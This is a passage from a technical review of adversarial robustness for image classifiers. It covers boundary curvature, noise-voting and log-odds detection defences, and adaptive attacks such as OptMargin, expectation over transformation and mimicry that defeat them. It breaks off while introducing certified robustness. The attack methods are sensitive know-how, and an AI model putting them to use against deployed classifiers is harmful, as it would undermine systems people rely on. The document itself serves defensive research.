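Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary. For two networks, they moved each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to the nearest point on the boundary and computed how the boundary curves there in every direction. It was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The strong curves bent both ways, but with a consistent bias that made the wrong region bulge towards the clean image on average.

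They call this negative curvature because they define the sign from the clean image's side. Seen from an adversarial example just across the boundary, the same surface has positive curvature, and the true class wraps around the example. This is the case κ > 0 in the derivation above. Using only the sign of the average curvature, they identified 97 per cent of the clean images and 96 per cent of the adversarial ones on one network, and 94 and 93 per cent on the other.

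The strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. The researchers extracted 200 directions in which the boundary tended to curve from 100 training images, and the boundary also curved strongly in the leading ones on new images. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the published version of this work, that adversarial changes lie largely in these directions. The part of an adversarial change within the 200-dimensional subspace had 64 per cent of the full length on one network and 60 per cent on the other, compared with 25 per cent for random noise. This is a mixed result for a vote, because the average curvature has the right sign but much of it is in a small number of directions, where it helps less than the same amount spread evenly.

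The preprint also describes a way to recover the true label from the curvature, without a vote. For each rival label, the algorithm takes the boundary between that label and the network's label and averages its curvature over random directions. If the overall average is above a threshold, the algorithm flags the image as adversarial and returns the rival with the highest curvature. On ImageNet, against DeepFool, it returned the true label for 92 per cent of adversarial examples on GoogLeNet, 88 per cent on CaffeNet and 74 per cent on VGG-19. The method depended on the examples lying close to the boundary. When the researchers multiplied the changes to the images by two and by five on GoogLeNet, detection became less accurate.

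The true class can surround an adversarial example in most directions, but the example is still connected to the main region of the class the network wrongly assigns it. On CaffeNet, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, each made up of an adversarial image and an ordinary image that the network gave the same label. For every pair, they found an almost straight path between the two images that never left that label's region.

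Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, after replacing its activation functions with smooth ones so that curvature was well defined. As in earlier measurements, the average curvature near clean images tended to be negative, although every boundary point they examined curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others.

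They also searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions, each leading from a clean image to a nearby boundary. On the ordinarily trained network, a change of L2 length 0.5 along any one of the first ten directions was enough to cause an error, for every image. They take this as evidence against isolated pockets and sharp protrusions of the boundary. The true class could still surround an adversarial example, because an attacker can choose one of these directions, while random noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions and puts on average only 1.6 per cent of its squared length into any given 50.

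Paiton and colleagues included adversarial training in their comparison. This method trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It moved the boundaries further from the images, which makes attacks harder, but it also made the boundaries flatter. By the formula above, an attack that crosses a flatter boundary should be harder to undo with a vote, though they did not test this.

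### Surrounded by the true class, yet not recovered

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) examined how noise affects adversarial examples from PGD, the attack that keeps going after it has succeeded. They limited its changes to 8 brightness steps per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, just enough for almost every attack to succeed.

They first used DeepFool and a binary search to measure how far each image lay from the nearest boundary. The average L2 distance was 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for clean images, so the adversarial examples were slightly further away. On the straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one, the label changed after 43 per cent of the way on average. These measurements ruled out the simplest explanation for any difference between the two kinds of image, that adversarial examples lie closer to a boundary. If distance alone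 decided how an image responds to noise, the adversarial examples would have been more stable than the clean images.

They then mapped the network's probability for the true label around the adversarial example. Each map was a plane through the clean image and its adversarial version, with a random perpendicular direction as the second axis, and they averaged the probability over many such planes. The adversarial example lay in a cone where this probability was low, with the true class on either side. In their words, it is "statistically speaking" surrounded by the natural class.

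Roth and colleagues found that with small and moderate noise, the probability of the true label rose faster than that of the strongest other label but never became the highest. This was less favourable than one would expect if noise carried most copies out of the cone, which would let the vote succeed. They conclude that adding noise alone does not recover the true label in general, and that unstructured noise usually reduces accuracy too much for what it gains.

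Depth explains at least part of the contrast with Cao and Gong's best results. On the bump with κ = 0.01, if an example is at a depth of 0.5 instead of 0.1, more than 99.9 per cent of its copies still get the wrong label at σ = 0.1, and that label loses its majority only when σ exceeds 0.18. With that much noise, the vote may already be mislabelling clean images if the network was never trained on noisy ones. Consistent with this, the iterated attack in Cao and Gong's tests, a close relative of PGD, still beat the vote on 85 of 100 CIFAR-10 images when any wrong label counted as a success.

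The two groups also measured different things. Roth and colleagues tracked average probabilities, whereas a vote counts the top label for each copy. If the attacker's label gets near-certainty on a minority of copies and the true label wins narrowly on the rest, the attacker's label can have the higher average probability even though the true label wins the vote.

### Measuring the shift instead of counting votes

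Roth and colleagues built a defence on the shift in probability. They reasoned that noise can reveal the true label by moving the network's scores towards it, even if that label never gets the highest score.

Let f_y(x) be the network's raw score for label y, before conversion to a probability. Suppose that the network labels an input x as y, and let z be any other label. The log-odds of z against y are

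f_z(x) − f_y(x),

which is negative as long as y is ahead. The test then runs as follows:

1. Add noise η to x many times, and record how much the log-odds change each time: [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].
2. Standardise each change, by subtracting the mean change for the same pair of labels on clean training images and dividing by its standard deviation. This is necessary because some pairs, such as cats and dogs, are easier to confuse than others.
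3. Average the standardised changes over the noise, and compare the result with a threshold for that pair of labels. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds so that the test would wrongly flag about 1 per cent of clean images.
4. If any label z exceeds its threshold, flag the input as adversarial. The simplest correction is to return the label that exceeds its threshold by the most.

This test can work where a vote fails, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog scores 12 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", and noise typically changes these scores to 10.5 and 9.5. "Cat" is still ahead on most copies, so the vote returns "cat". But the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" have risen from −4 to −1, a change of 3. If noise raises them by only 0.5 on average for genuine pictures of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised change is (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5, and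 the test flags the picture and suggests "dog" as the label.

The test is closely related to the curvature method. When the noise is small and the scores are smooth functions of the input, the first-order effects of the noise cancel on average, leaving σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of the log-odds. This quantity measures how the scores bend around x, and the test can estimate it from the network's outputs alone. The test would detect nothing with a purely linear classifier, because the average shift in the log-odds would be zero.

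For CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues improved the correction step by training a small additional classifier on the standardised changes, using PGD examples. The results on three networks, from the largest to the smallest, were:

| Network | Clean images flagged | Adversarial examples flagged | Clean accuracy, before and after | Adversarial accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.2%, 96.0% | 2.6%, 92.7% |
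| 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.8%, 93.6% | 3.9%, 89.5% |
| 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 73.5%, 71.0% | 14.5%, 67.6% |

On five ImageNet networks, the test flagged between 99.6 and 99.9 per cent of adversarial examples and between 0.3 and 1.9 per cent of clean images. Roth and colleagues reported corrected labels only for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet results show that noise exposes an attack but don't establish whether it reveals the true label among 1,000 classes.

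The test did less well against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the kind that a vote undoes best. On the 7-layer network it flagged 91.6 per cent of those examples but also wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of clean images. After correction, accuracy on the adversarial examples was 77.9 per cent. This may be partly because the researchers had calibrated the test on PGD, but they also expected weaker attacks to be harder to detect in general. If they are right, the two defences have opposite strengths, since a vote works best when the attack barely crosses the boundary. All these figures come from attacks that ignored the defence, and later attacks that took the noise into account defeated the test.

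### Persistence: how much noise a label survives

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured the stability of a label with a single number. They call a point x (γ, σ)-stable if a noisy copy at noise level σ gets the same label as x with probability at least γ. The γ-persistence of x is the largest noise level below which x is always (γ, σ)-stable. They mostly used γ = 0.7, so the persistence of an image is the noise level at which its label's vote share first falls below 70 per cent. They estimated it by sampling copies at successive noise levels and narrowing the range.

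Persistence can distinguish flat boundaries from curved ones. At a flat boundary, the 0.7-persistence of a point is about 1.9 times its distance from the boundary, whichever side it is on. A clean image and an adversarial example both 0.1 from the boundary would each have a persistence of 0.19. On the bump with κ = 0.01, the adversarial example's persistence drops to 0.065. In that model, at least 99 per cent of the clean image's noisy copies keep its label at any noise level, so its persistence has no limit.

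The ImageNet results resemble the curved case. Bell and colleagues attacked photographs of goldfinches, aiming for 28 randomly chosen wrong labels. On the network vgg16, the average persistence was 0.0146 for clean images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones, a thirteenfold difference. On the older network alexnet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. Along a straight line from a goldfinch image to its adversarial version, persistence dropped sharply where the label changed. They read this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the true class, since persistence would be similar on both sides of a flat boundary. The averages cover a single class, so the ratios may not hold for other images.

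On MNIST they compared networks of different sizes, with 300 clean and 300 adversarial images for each:

| Network | Test accuracy | Persistence, clean | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Single layer, medium regularisation | 90.8% | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| Single layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.3% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
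| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.79 | 0.093 |

(Regularisation here is a penalty on large weights, which keeps the network simple.)

In the single-layer networks, adversarial examples are instead more stable than clean images. Bell and colleagues explain that these networks are so hard to fool that a successful attack needs a very large change, which often makes the result more stable than a natural image. The flat-boundary formula also predicts this, because a single layer is practically a linear classifier. With no curvature to undo the attack, stability depends only on depth past the boundary. The networks with two hidden layers fall in between. Adversarial examples are much less stable than clean images only in the convolutional networks.

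Low persistence means that the attacker's label quickly loses its share of the vote as noise increases, but the true label doesn't necessarily replace it. Bell and colleagues plotted every label's share at increasing noise levels, drawing 100 copies at each level. When an attack had made vgg16 classify a goldfinch as an indigo bunting (another bird), the attacker's label fell away quickly and "goldfinch" had the largest share, but only over a short range of noise levels before other labels dominated. In other examples, including a goldfinch that an attack had turned into an alligator lizard, the true label never had the largest share. Some unrelated "background" class often won instead.

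This matches a detail in Cao and Gong's results, where the vote often returned a digit that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one. Any loss of stability can help a defender detect an attack, but recovering the label also requires most of the copies that leave the attacker's region to land in the region of the true class.

### The range of noise that works

Together, the derivation and the measurements suggest that a vote recovers the label only when the noise level is neither too low nor too high.

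The lower end is the noise level at which the attacker's label loses its lead. With two labels it is roughly √(2m/(κ(d − 1))), where κ is now the average curvature of the boundary around x'. It exists only if that average is positive, which means that the true class, on balance, curves around the example. This appears to be typical of deep networks trained in the ordinary way, but not of linear ones. The lower end also rises with the square root of the depth. In the CIFAR-10 example it is 0.08 at a depth of 0.1, 0.16 at a depth of 0.4 and 0.26 at a depth of 1.

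The upper end of the range is the noise level at which other labels overtake the true one, and it depends mainly on how well the base classifier handles noisy images. For the third label in the example, it is also about 0.26, so the vote would not work at any noise level against an attack that reaches a depth of 1. The range was narrow for the goldfinch classified as an indigo bunting, and no noise level worked for the one classified as an alligator lizard.

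The formula is only a guide to real networks. Researchers measured curvature at single points on the boundary, but the noise in a vote moves copies much further than the distance to that boundary, to places where the curvature may be quite different. The formula does explain why a vote can undo DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack at its lowest confidence setting but fail against PGD on the same network. It also shows that an attacker who knows about the vote can try to raise the lower end by pushing the example deeper into the wrong region or by placing it where the boundary is flatter.

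## 2017–2022: Attackers who plan for the noise

An ordinary attack tries to fool the base classifier at a single point. An attacker who knows the distribution of the defender's noise η can aim at the noisy copies instead. Given an image x with true label y, this attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise E[L(x + δ + η, y)] over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

Here L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets more wrong; E is the average over the noise; and B is the largest change the attacker allows. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT) because it works for random rotations or rescalings as well as added noise. A change that works well on average will usually make the classifier misclassify most of the copies in any vote.

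*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier that averages its scores over a random transformation T, F(x) = E[f(T(x))], is deterministic even though T is random. The smoothed classifier g is also deterministic, so it can have its own adversarial examples.

The bump model of a curved boundary gives an idea of how far past the boundary an attacker must push an image for the wrong label to win the vote. In that model, the distance must exceed κ(d − 1)σ²/2. With κ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, this threshold is 0.15 at σ = 0.1 and 0.61 at σ = 0.2. The attacker doesn't have to match the length of the noise, which is about 5.5 at σ = 0.1.

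### OptMargin

Cao and Gong's high-confidence attacks on their own vote aimed at only a single point. He, Li and Song (2018) introduced the OptMargin attack in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*. It seeks the smallest change that makes the base classifier wrong on both the altered image and 19 points around it in fixed random directions. This small sample of 20 points approximates the average in the formula.

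They tested it on Cao and Gong's vote, with the same cube sizes but 100 copies per image instead of 1,000. For comparison they ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack at its lowest confidence setting. They used 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 450 from ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that received the true label:

| Images | MNIST, no vote | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, vote | ImageNet, no vote | ImageNet, vote |
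|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% | 65% | 66% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 64% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 16% |

The middle row shows the effect that made voting attractive, which extends to ImageNet, a dataset Cao and Gong had not tried. On ImageNet, the vote was almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. In the bottom row, the effect nearly disappears, although the networks and noise are the same.

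OptMargin needed larger changes. The root-mean-square change per pixel value rose from 0.073 to 0.158 on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1), which is visible, though the digit remains easy to read. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.82 to 1.13 brightness steps out of 255. On ImageNet it roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 of a step, which is still less than the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

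These figures probably overstate what it takes to beat the vote. He et al. placed the 19 neighbours farther from the input than the vote typically places its copies, about 1.7 times as far on MNIST and 2.7 times on CIFAR-10. They also required all 20 points to be misclassified, while a vote fails if most copies are. Cao and Gong had already beaten the MNIST vote with only about a third more distortion by searching over confidence settings for each image.

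Adversarial training did not make the vote reliable against OptMargin. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the vote recovered the true label for 79 per cent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack. If that network's boundaries were flatter than usual, like those Paiton and colleagues later measured, they were still curved enough for the vote to recover examples right at the boundary. But the vote recovered only 5 per cent of OptMargin's examples, whose changes were only 7 per cent larger. On MNIST, adding the vote to an adversarially trained network could even reduce accuracy. The network labelled 94 per cent of FGSM examples correctly by itself and 54 per cent with the vote.

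### What surrounds an OptMargin example

He and colleagues also measured the distance from each image to the nearest change of label along 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST. Around the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, a short step in almost any direction led back to the true class. Around OptMargin examples, the median distance to a change of label was greater than the distance at which the vote samples, and many of the copies therefore kept the wrong label. On MNIST, the directions that did leave the wrong region also led to the true class less often.

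OptMargin examples were still less stable than clean images. He and colleagues trained a small network to tell the two apart using the boundary distances and the classes on the other side. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this detector wrongly flagged 8.4 per cent of clean images and missed 5.3 per cent of OptMargin examples. This accuracy depended on training the detector on OptMargin examples. When they trained it only on examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, it missed between 40 and 74 per cent of OptMargin examples, depending on the dataset and network. Collecting the distances was also slow, taking around 70 seconds for one clean image in the slowest case.

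They left open whether an attacker could make the surroundings of an adversarial example look like those of a clean image. Attacks on the log-odds test soon answered a closely related question.

### Random resizing and padding

Varied copies can also be made by randomly resizing and repositioning an image. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299-pixel-square ImageNet photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels square, then placed it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels square. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining and loses little accuracy. On 5,000 images that all the test networks had classified correctly, the networks were still right 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

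They tested three kinds of attacker on a network called Inception-v3. The first did not know about the defence, the second prepared for one fixed pattern, and the third tried to fool 21 fixed patterns together. Accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Attack | Defence unknown | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
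| FGSM, 10 brightness steps | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |

Resizing the image by a single pixel restored most labels against the two minimum-distortion attacks. Xie and colleagues also entered the defence in a public contest in 2017. They averaged an adversarially trained network's predictions over 30 random patterns per image and came second among 107 teams. The same kind of network without the random patterns ranked 56th.

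As the right-hand column shows, preparing Carlini and Wagner's attack for only 21 of the 12,528 patterns was already enough to cut accuracy by a third. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns "computationally impossible", because optimising against so many at once would take extremely long and might never converge.

Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need to try every pattern. They drew patterns at random during the attack and optimised the average, as in the formula above. With changes of at most 8 brightness steps, accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero. Every attack produced the wrong label they had chosen, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They thought the earlier attack had failed because it overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns.

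### How randomness can mislead an evaluation

Athalye and colleagues found seven defences, including random resizing, that deprive attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. They call this obfuscated gradients, and it can happen in three ways. A processing step may have no gradient, a very long chain of computations may make the gradient vanish or explode, or randomness may change the gradient each time it is computed.

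Noise makes the gradient from a single draw an unreliable guide for an attack. For one pixel, let μ be the gradient averaged over the noise, and suppose that the gradient from a single draw is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation s. One draw then points in the right direction with probability Φ(μ/s). If μ is a tenth of s, that is 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Averaging k draws raises the probability to Φ(√k·μ/s), which is 84 per cent for 100 draws. An evaluator who runs the attack for a few steps with one draw each will see little progress and may mistake this for robustness.

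One warning sign, according to Athalye and colleagues, is that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, which should be stronger. Xie and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Without the defence, the model classified no images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack and 33 per cent under single-step FGSM. With the defence, FGSM was by far the more damaging attack. But the reversal is partly due to Carlini and Wagner's attack stopping just past the decision boundary, while FGSM always uses the full perturbation it is allowed.

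Averaging within each step is often unnecessary, however, because the errors from fresh random draws cancel over many steps. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated the attacks on five randomised defences with only one random draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of images. Against random resizing and padding, the attack succeeded on every image after 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the earlier evaluation. Averaging made a clear difference only with stronger randomness, such as Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

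Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Stochastic Security* warns that an evaluator who samples too few copies may count an image as a successful attack even though the full average would classify it correctly. A defender who takes few samples in actual use has the same problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a randomised classifier that used ten samples per class and mislabelled some unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could submit such an image repeatedly until it was mislabelled.

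### The defeat of the log-odds test

Roth and colleagues' test looks for scores that shift towards another label when noise is added. They also tried an attack designed with the test in mind, which averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies at every step. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, this attack cut the detection rate from 99.1 to 71.4 per cent and accuracy after correction from 92.7 to 56.0 per cent. Without the defence, accuracy under the same attack was 2.8 per cent, so the test seemed to offer real protection even in the worst case.

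Tramèr and colleagues found that this attacker had pursued the wrong goal. Leaving aside the standardisation, the test's measure for the network's label y and a rival label z splits into two parts:

E[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] + [f_y(x) − f_z(x)].

The first part is the rival class's lead over y when there is noise, and is normally negative. The second is the network's confidence in y without noise. For a clean image the two nearly cancel. The network has low confidence in Carlini and Wagner's examples, but noise easily changes their label, which makes the first part too large. The network has far more confidence in PGD examples than in any natural image, which makes the second part too large. Averaging PGD over the noise lowers the first part but doesn't stop the second from growing, so the examples withstand noise better but are easier to detect.

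To make an altered image look ordinary, their own attack matched the network's scores for it to the scores for a real image of another class. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, every example fooled the classifier and the test detected 17 per cent of them, or 10 per cent in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they also matched the scores under noise, the test detected none, so it flagged attacks less often than clean images.

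Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently arrived at almost the same attack. Their mimicry attack, on a different CIFAR-10 network, matched the average scores of clean images in the target class, both with and without noise. With thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of clean images, the test caught about 97 per cent of standard attacks at all but the smallest noise level. It caught between 4 and 78 per cent of attacks that only averaged over noise, depending on the noise level. The mimicry attack reduced detection to 0.3 per cent or less.

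They then tried to repair the defence. Over 25 rounds, they alternately trained a detector on the latest attacks and generated new attacks against the latest detector. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the final detector caught 83 per cent of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9 per cent of examples designed to evade it.

For standard adversarial examples, they found a range of noise levels at which the true label had the highest average probability. Roth and colleagues had found no such range for PGD on their network, so even for similar attacks the outcome varies from one network to another. For the mimicry examples, the true label was never the most probable at any noise level they plotted. This suggests that a vote would have failed too, although average probability is not quite the same as vote share. Their maps of the area around these examples no longer showed the cone with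 the true class on either side, and the examples were nearly as stable under noise as clean images.

### When a network learns to ignore the noise

The attacks so far do not show whether a stronger random transformation would help. Stronger transformations usually lower accuracy on clean images, so defenders typically train the network on transformed images to compensate. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If a classifier gives every input the same label with and without the transformation, the vote always returns that label, even when it is wrong.

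They illustrate this with a problem in which each input is a single number. The numbers in one class follow a bell curve centred on +1 and those in the other a bell curve centred on −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds random noise with mean 1, which shifts everything to the right, and retraining moves the boundary to match. With noise of standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can shift inputs by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

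| Classifier | Right without attack | Right with and without attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise helps at first but retraining and voting then remove the benefit. The noise never increases the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, which is shown in the middle column. The apparent gain in the last column arises because the noise causes errors on inputs that were easy to attack, and that column then excludes them.

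Their theorem, which generalises this example, has limited relevance to the vote because the decision boundary here is a single point on a line, with none of the curvature that label recovery depends on.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps and votes over 500 copies. The experiments tested BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row. Training on transformed images raised accuracy on clean images above 90 per cent, but the attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks rarely worked on the original network but worked much more often after it was trained to handle the noise.

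Label recovery requires a network whose predictions stay stable when noise is added to clean images but change when it is added to adversarial ones. Training on noisy clean images aims only to stabilise predictions on clean images, and these results indicate that it tends to stabilise them on adversarial examples too. Gao and colleagues recommend that future defences confine the variation to adversarial inputs, but they don't offer a way to do so against an attacker trying to prevent it.

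Smoothing still gave some protection on ImageNet, where they attacked the networks that Cohen and colleagues had built for smoothing at σ = 0.5. A targeted attack with ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3 per cent of the time, whereas attacks on BaRT almost always succeeded. They also exempt randomized smoothing from their criticism when it is used to prove that a label cannot change.

### What the noise still costs an attacker

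Randomness forces attacks to make larger changes, which is a real gain for the defence. But OptMargin's extra 37 per cent on CIFAR-10 is an increase from a very low base, and its average change of 1.13 brightness steps is still well below the 8 steps per pixel that evaluations commonly allow.

A second reply is that planning for noise takes more computing. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of security: if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, "the robustness has not increased." He and colleagues note that the slowdown is greater for the defender, because their OptMargin attack evaluates 20 points at each step while the voting defence evaluates 100 for every image it classifies. Their slowest attack still took about eight minutes per image.

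The amount of computation an attack needs matters more when the defence also needs a lot. In diffusion-based purification, an image generator adds noise to the input and then removes it before classification. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one attack on such a defence used about 2,000 GPU hours. A second attack succeeded in two days on two GPUs, but against a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps.

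Averaging out the noise also helps attackers who can only submit queries. Gao and colleagues concede that randomness hinders an attacker with too few queries to do this. The defence's advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attacker who repeated queries and averaged the answers reached almost 80 per cent success against one earlier randomised defence and 70 per cent against two others.

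Game theory provides a more principled argument that randomness can help, even when the attacker knows everything except the outcome of the random choice. If a defender has two classifiers, each can be fooled by some small change to the input, and no small change fools both, then the attacker always wins against a defender who always uses the same classifier. The attacker wins only half the time if the defender tosses a coin to choose a classifier for each input.

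This argument supports a single random draw more than a vote, because with many draws the result becomes predictable and the attacker again faces one fixed classifier. The argument also needs classifiers with different weaknesses. A 200-step attack easily defeated 12,528 resizing patterns, which suggests that one network has mostly the same weaknesses across altered copies. Gao and colleagues propose splitting a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands in speech, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

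Evaluation is harder when the defence uses a single random draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* argues that an attack on the average over draws is then a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against one system and is tested against another. Such a test could overestimate robustness. The objection is much weaker for a vote over many copies, because the two systems are then practically the same.

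### Randomised image defences in 2025 and 2026

The same pattern appears in recent evaluations with newer models. *DRIFT* (2025) tested BaRT with adaptive attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps. BaRT's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on two of the networks, one of them a vision transformer, while the paper's own new defence kept more than 50 per cent on both.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applied smoothing to a readout that estimates whether a model's answer is right. Attacks prepared without the smoothing had little effect on the readout, but an attack averaged over the noise moved it up to nineteen times as far. That attack also lowered the readout's score on a standard measure of telling right answers from wrong ones to between 0.10 and 0.20, where guessing scores 0.5. At those scores, the readout tended to give wrong answers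 more confidence than right ones.

Researchers continue to propose randomised defences. *MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing against attacks that make vision transformers waste computation, and argues that averaging over the resizing would make an adaptive attack need much more computation. Xie and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is more cautious about its own method. The method keeps 76.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step attack, but accuracy kept falling as the attack took more steps, and the paper does not treat even its standard test for randomised defences as a worst case.

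Other defences have moved away from randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a fixed distortion of the scores shown to attackers who can only query the model, because averaging removes random variation but not a constant bias.

The most favourable numbers in these papers come from the defences' developers, including Roth and colleagues' 71.4 per cent in 2019. Tramèr and colleagues showed that such numbers may be weak evidence of robustness. They got around all thirteen published defences they examined, although the developers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks.

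### A fact about attacks, not about adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, gave an early reason to doubt that fragility under noise was part of what makes an input adversarial, which was a reasonable suspicion at the time. They defeated ten detectors and concluded that properties people believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Tramèr and colleagues later explained that the fragility arises because most standard attacks either stop unusually close to the boundary or push the network to unusually high confidence, though an attack can fool the network without doing either.

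A label recovery rate therefore applies only to the attack, network and noise level for which it was measured. A rate of 95 per cent against Carlini and Wagner's attack does not predict the rate against the next attack, which was 1 per cent on He and colleagues' MNIST network. Only a certified defence can guarantee a minimum rate.

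## 2018–2019: From an observation to a guarantee

The label recovery rates described so far came from counting the labels assigned to noisy copies of existing adversarial examples. In 2018, researchers began counting the labels assigned to noisy copies of the clean input instead, and using those counts to prove guarantees about every nearby input.

This is possible because noise makes nearby inputs hard to tell apart. Suppose a clean input x is altered to x' = x + δ, where δ has an L2 length of 0.5. Someone receives a copy of x or x', chosen with equal probability, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 added, and has to guess which input it came from. Only the copy's position along the direction of δ helps, and in that direction the two distributions are centred one standard deviation apart. The best possible guess is right 69 per cent of the time.

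A base classifier has no more information than this person, so no base classifier can give one label to nearly all copies of x and a different label to nearly all copies of x'. If the true label has a large enough vote share around x, it must also win the vote around x'. This argument depends only on the length of δ, not on how the attacker found it.

### The first bound, from differential privacy

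*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) uses the mathematics of differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely alters the probability of any result. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

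A randomised computation A has this property for changes of length up to L if, for any two inputs x and x' at most L apart and any set S of results,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^β · Pr[A(x') ∈ S] + γ.

The smaller β and γ are, the less the results can change. (The usual symbols are ε and δ, which already stand for the noise and the attack here.)

Let p_A be the vote share of the leading label around x and p_B the share of the runner-up. Applying the inequality in both directions gives two limits on what an attacker can do:

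- The leading label's share around x' is at least (p_A − γ)/e^β.
- Any other label's share around x' is at most e^β · p_B + γ.

The leading label therefore still wins at x' if

p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

Gaussian noise satisfies the privacy condition when β is at most 1 and σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β. The defender can measure the vote shares around x and solve for the largest L that meets both requirements.

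The defence built on this, PixelDP, averages the network's scores over the noise instead of counting labels, but the argument is the same. The defender can also add the noise after the network's first layer, provided there is a limit on how much that layer can magnify a change. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside an auto-encoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, and put this auto-encoder in front of an existing classifier to avoid training a large network from scratch.

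The result was a certified accuracy of about 60 per cent on ImageNet for L2 changes of up to 0.1. Accuracy on clean images fell from 77.5 to 69 per cent. A change of 0.1 is very small, equivalent to moving a single pixel value by 26 brightness steps, but earlier certified defences had not worked at all on networks of this size.

### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius from the same vote shares. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions P and Q differ. For an order α greater than 1 it is

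D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over Q. The argument has three steps:

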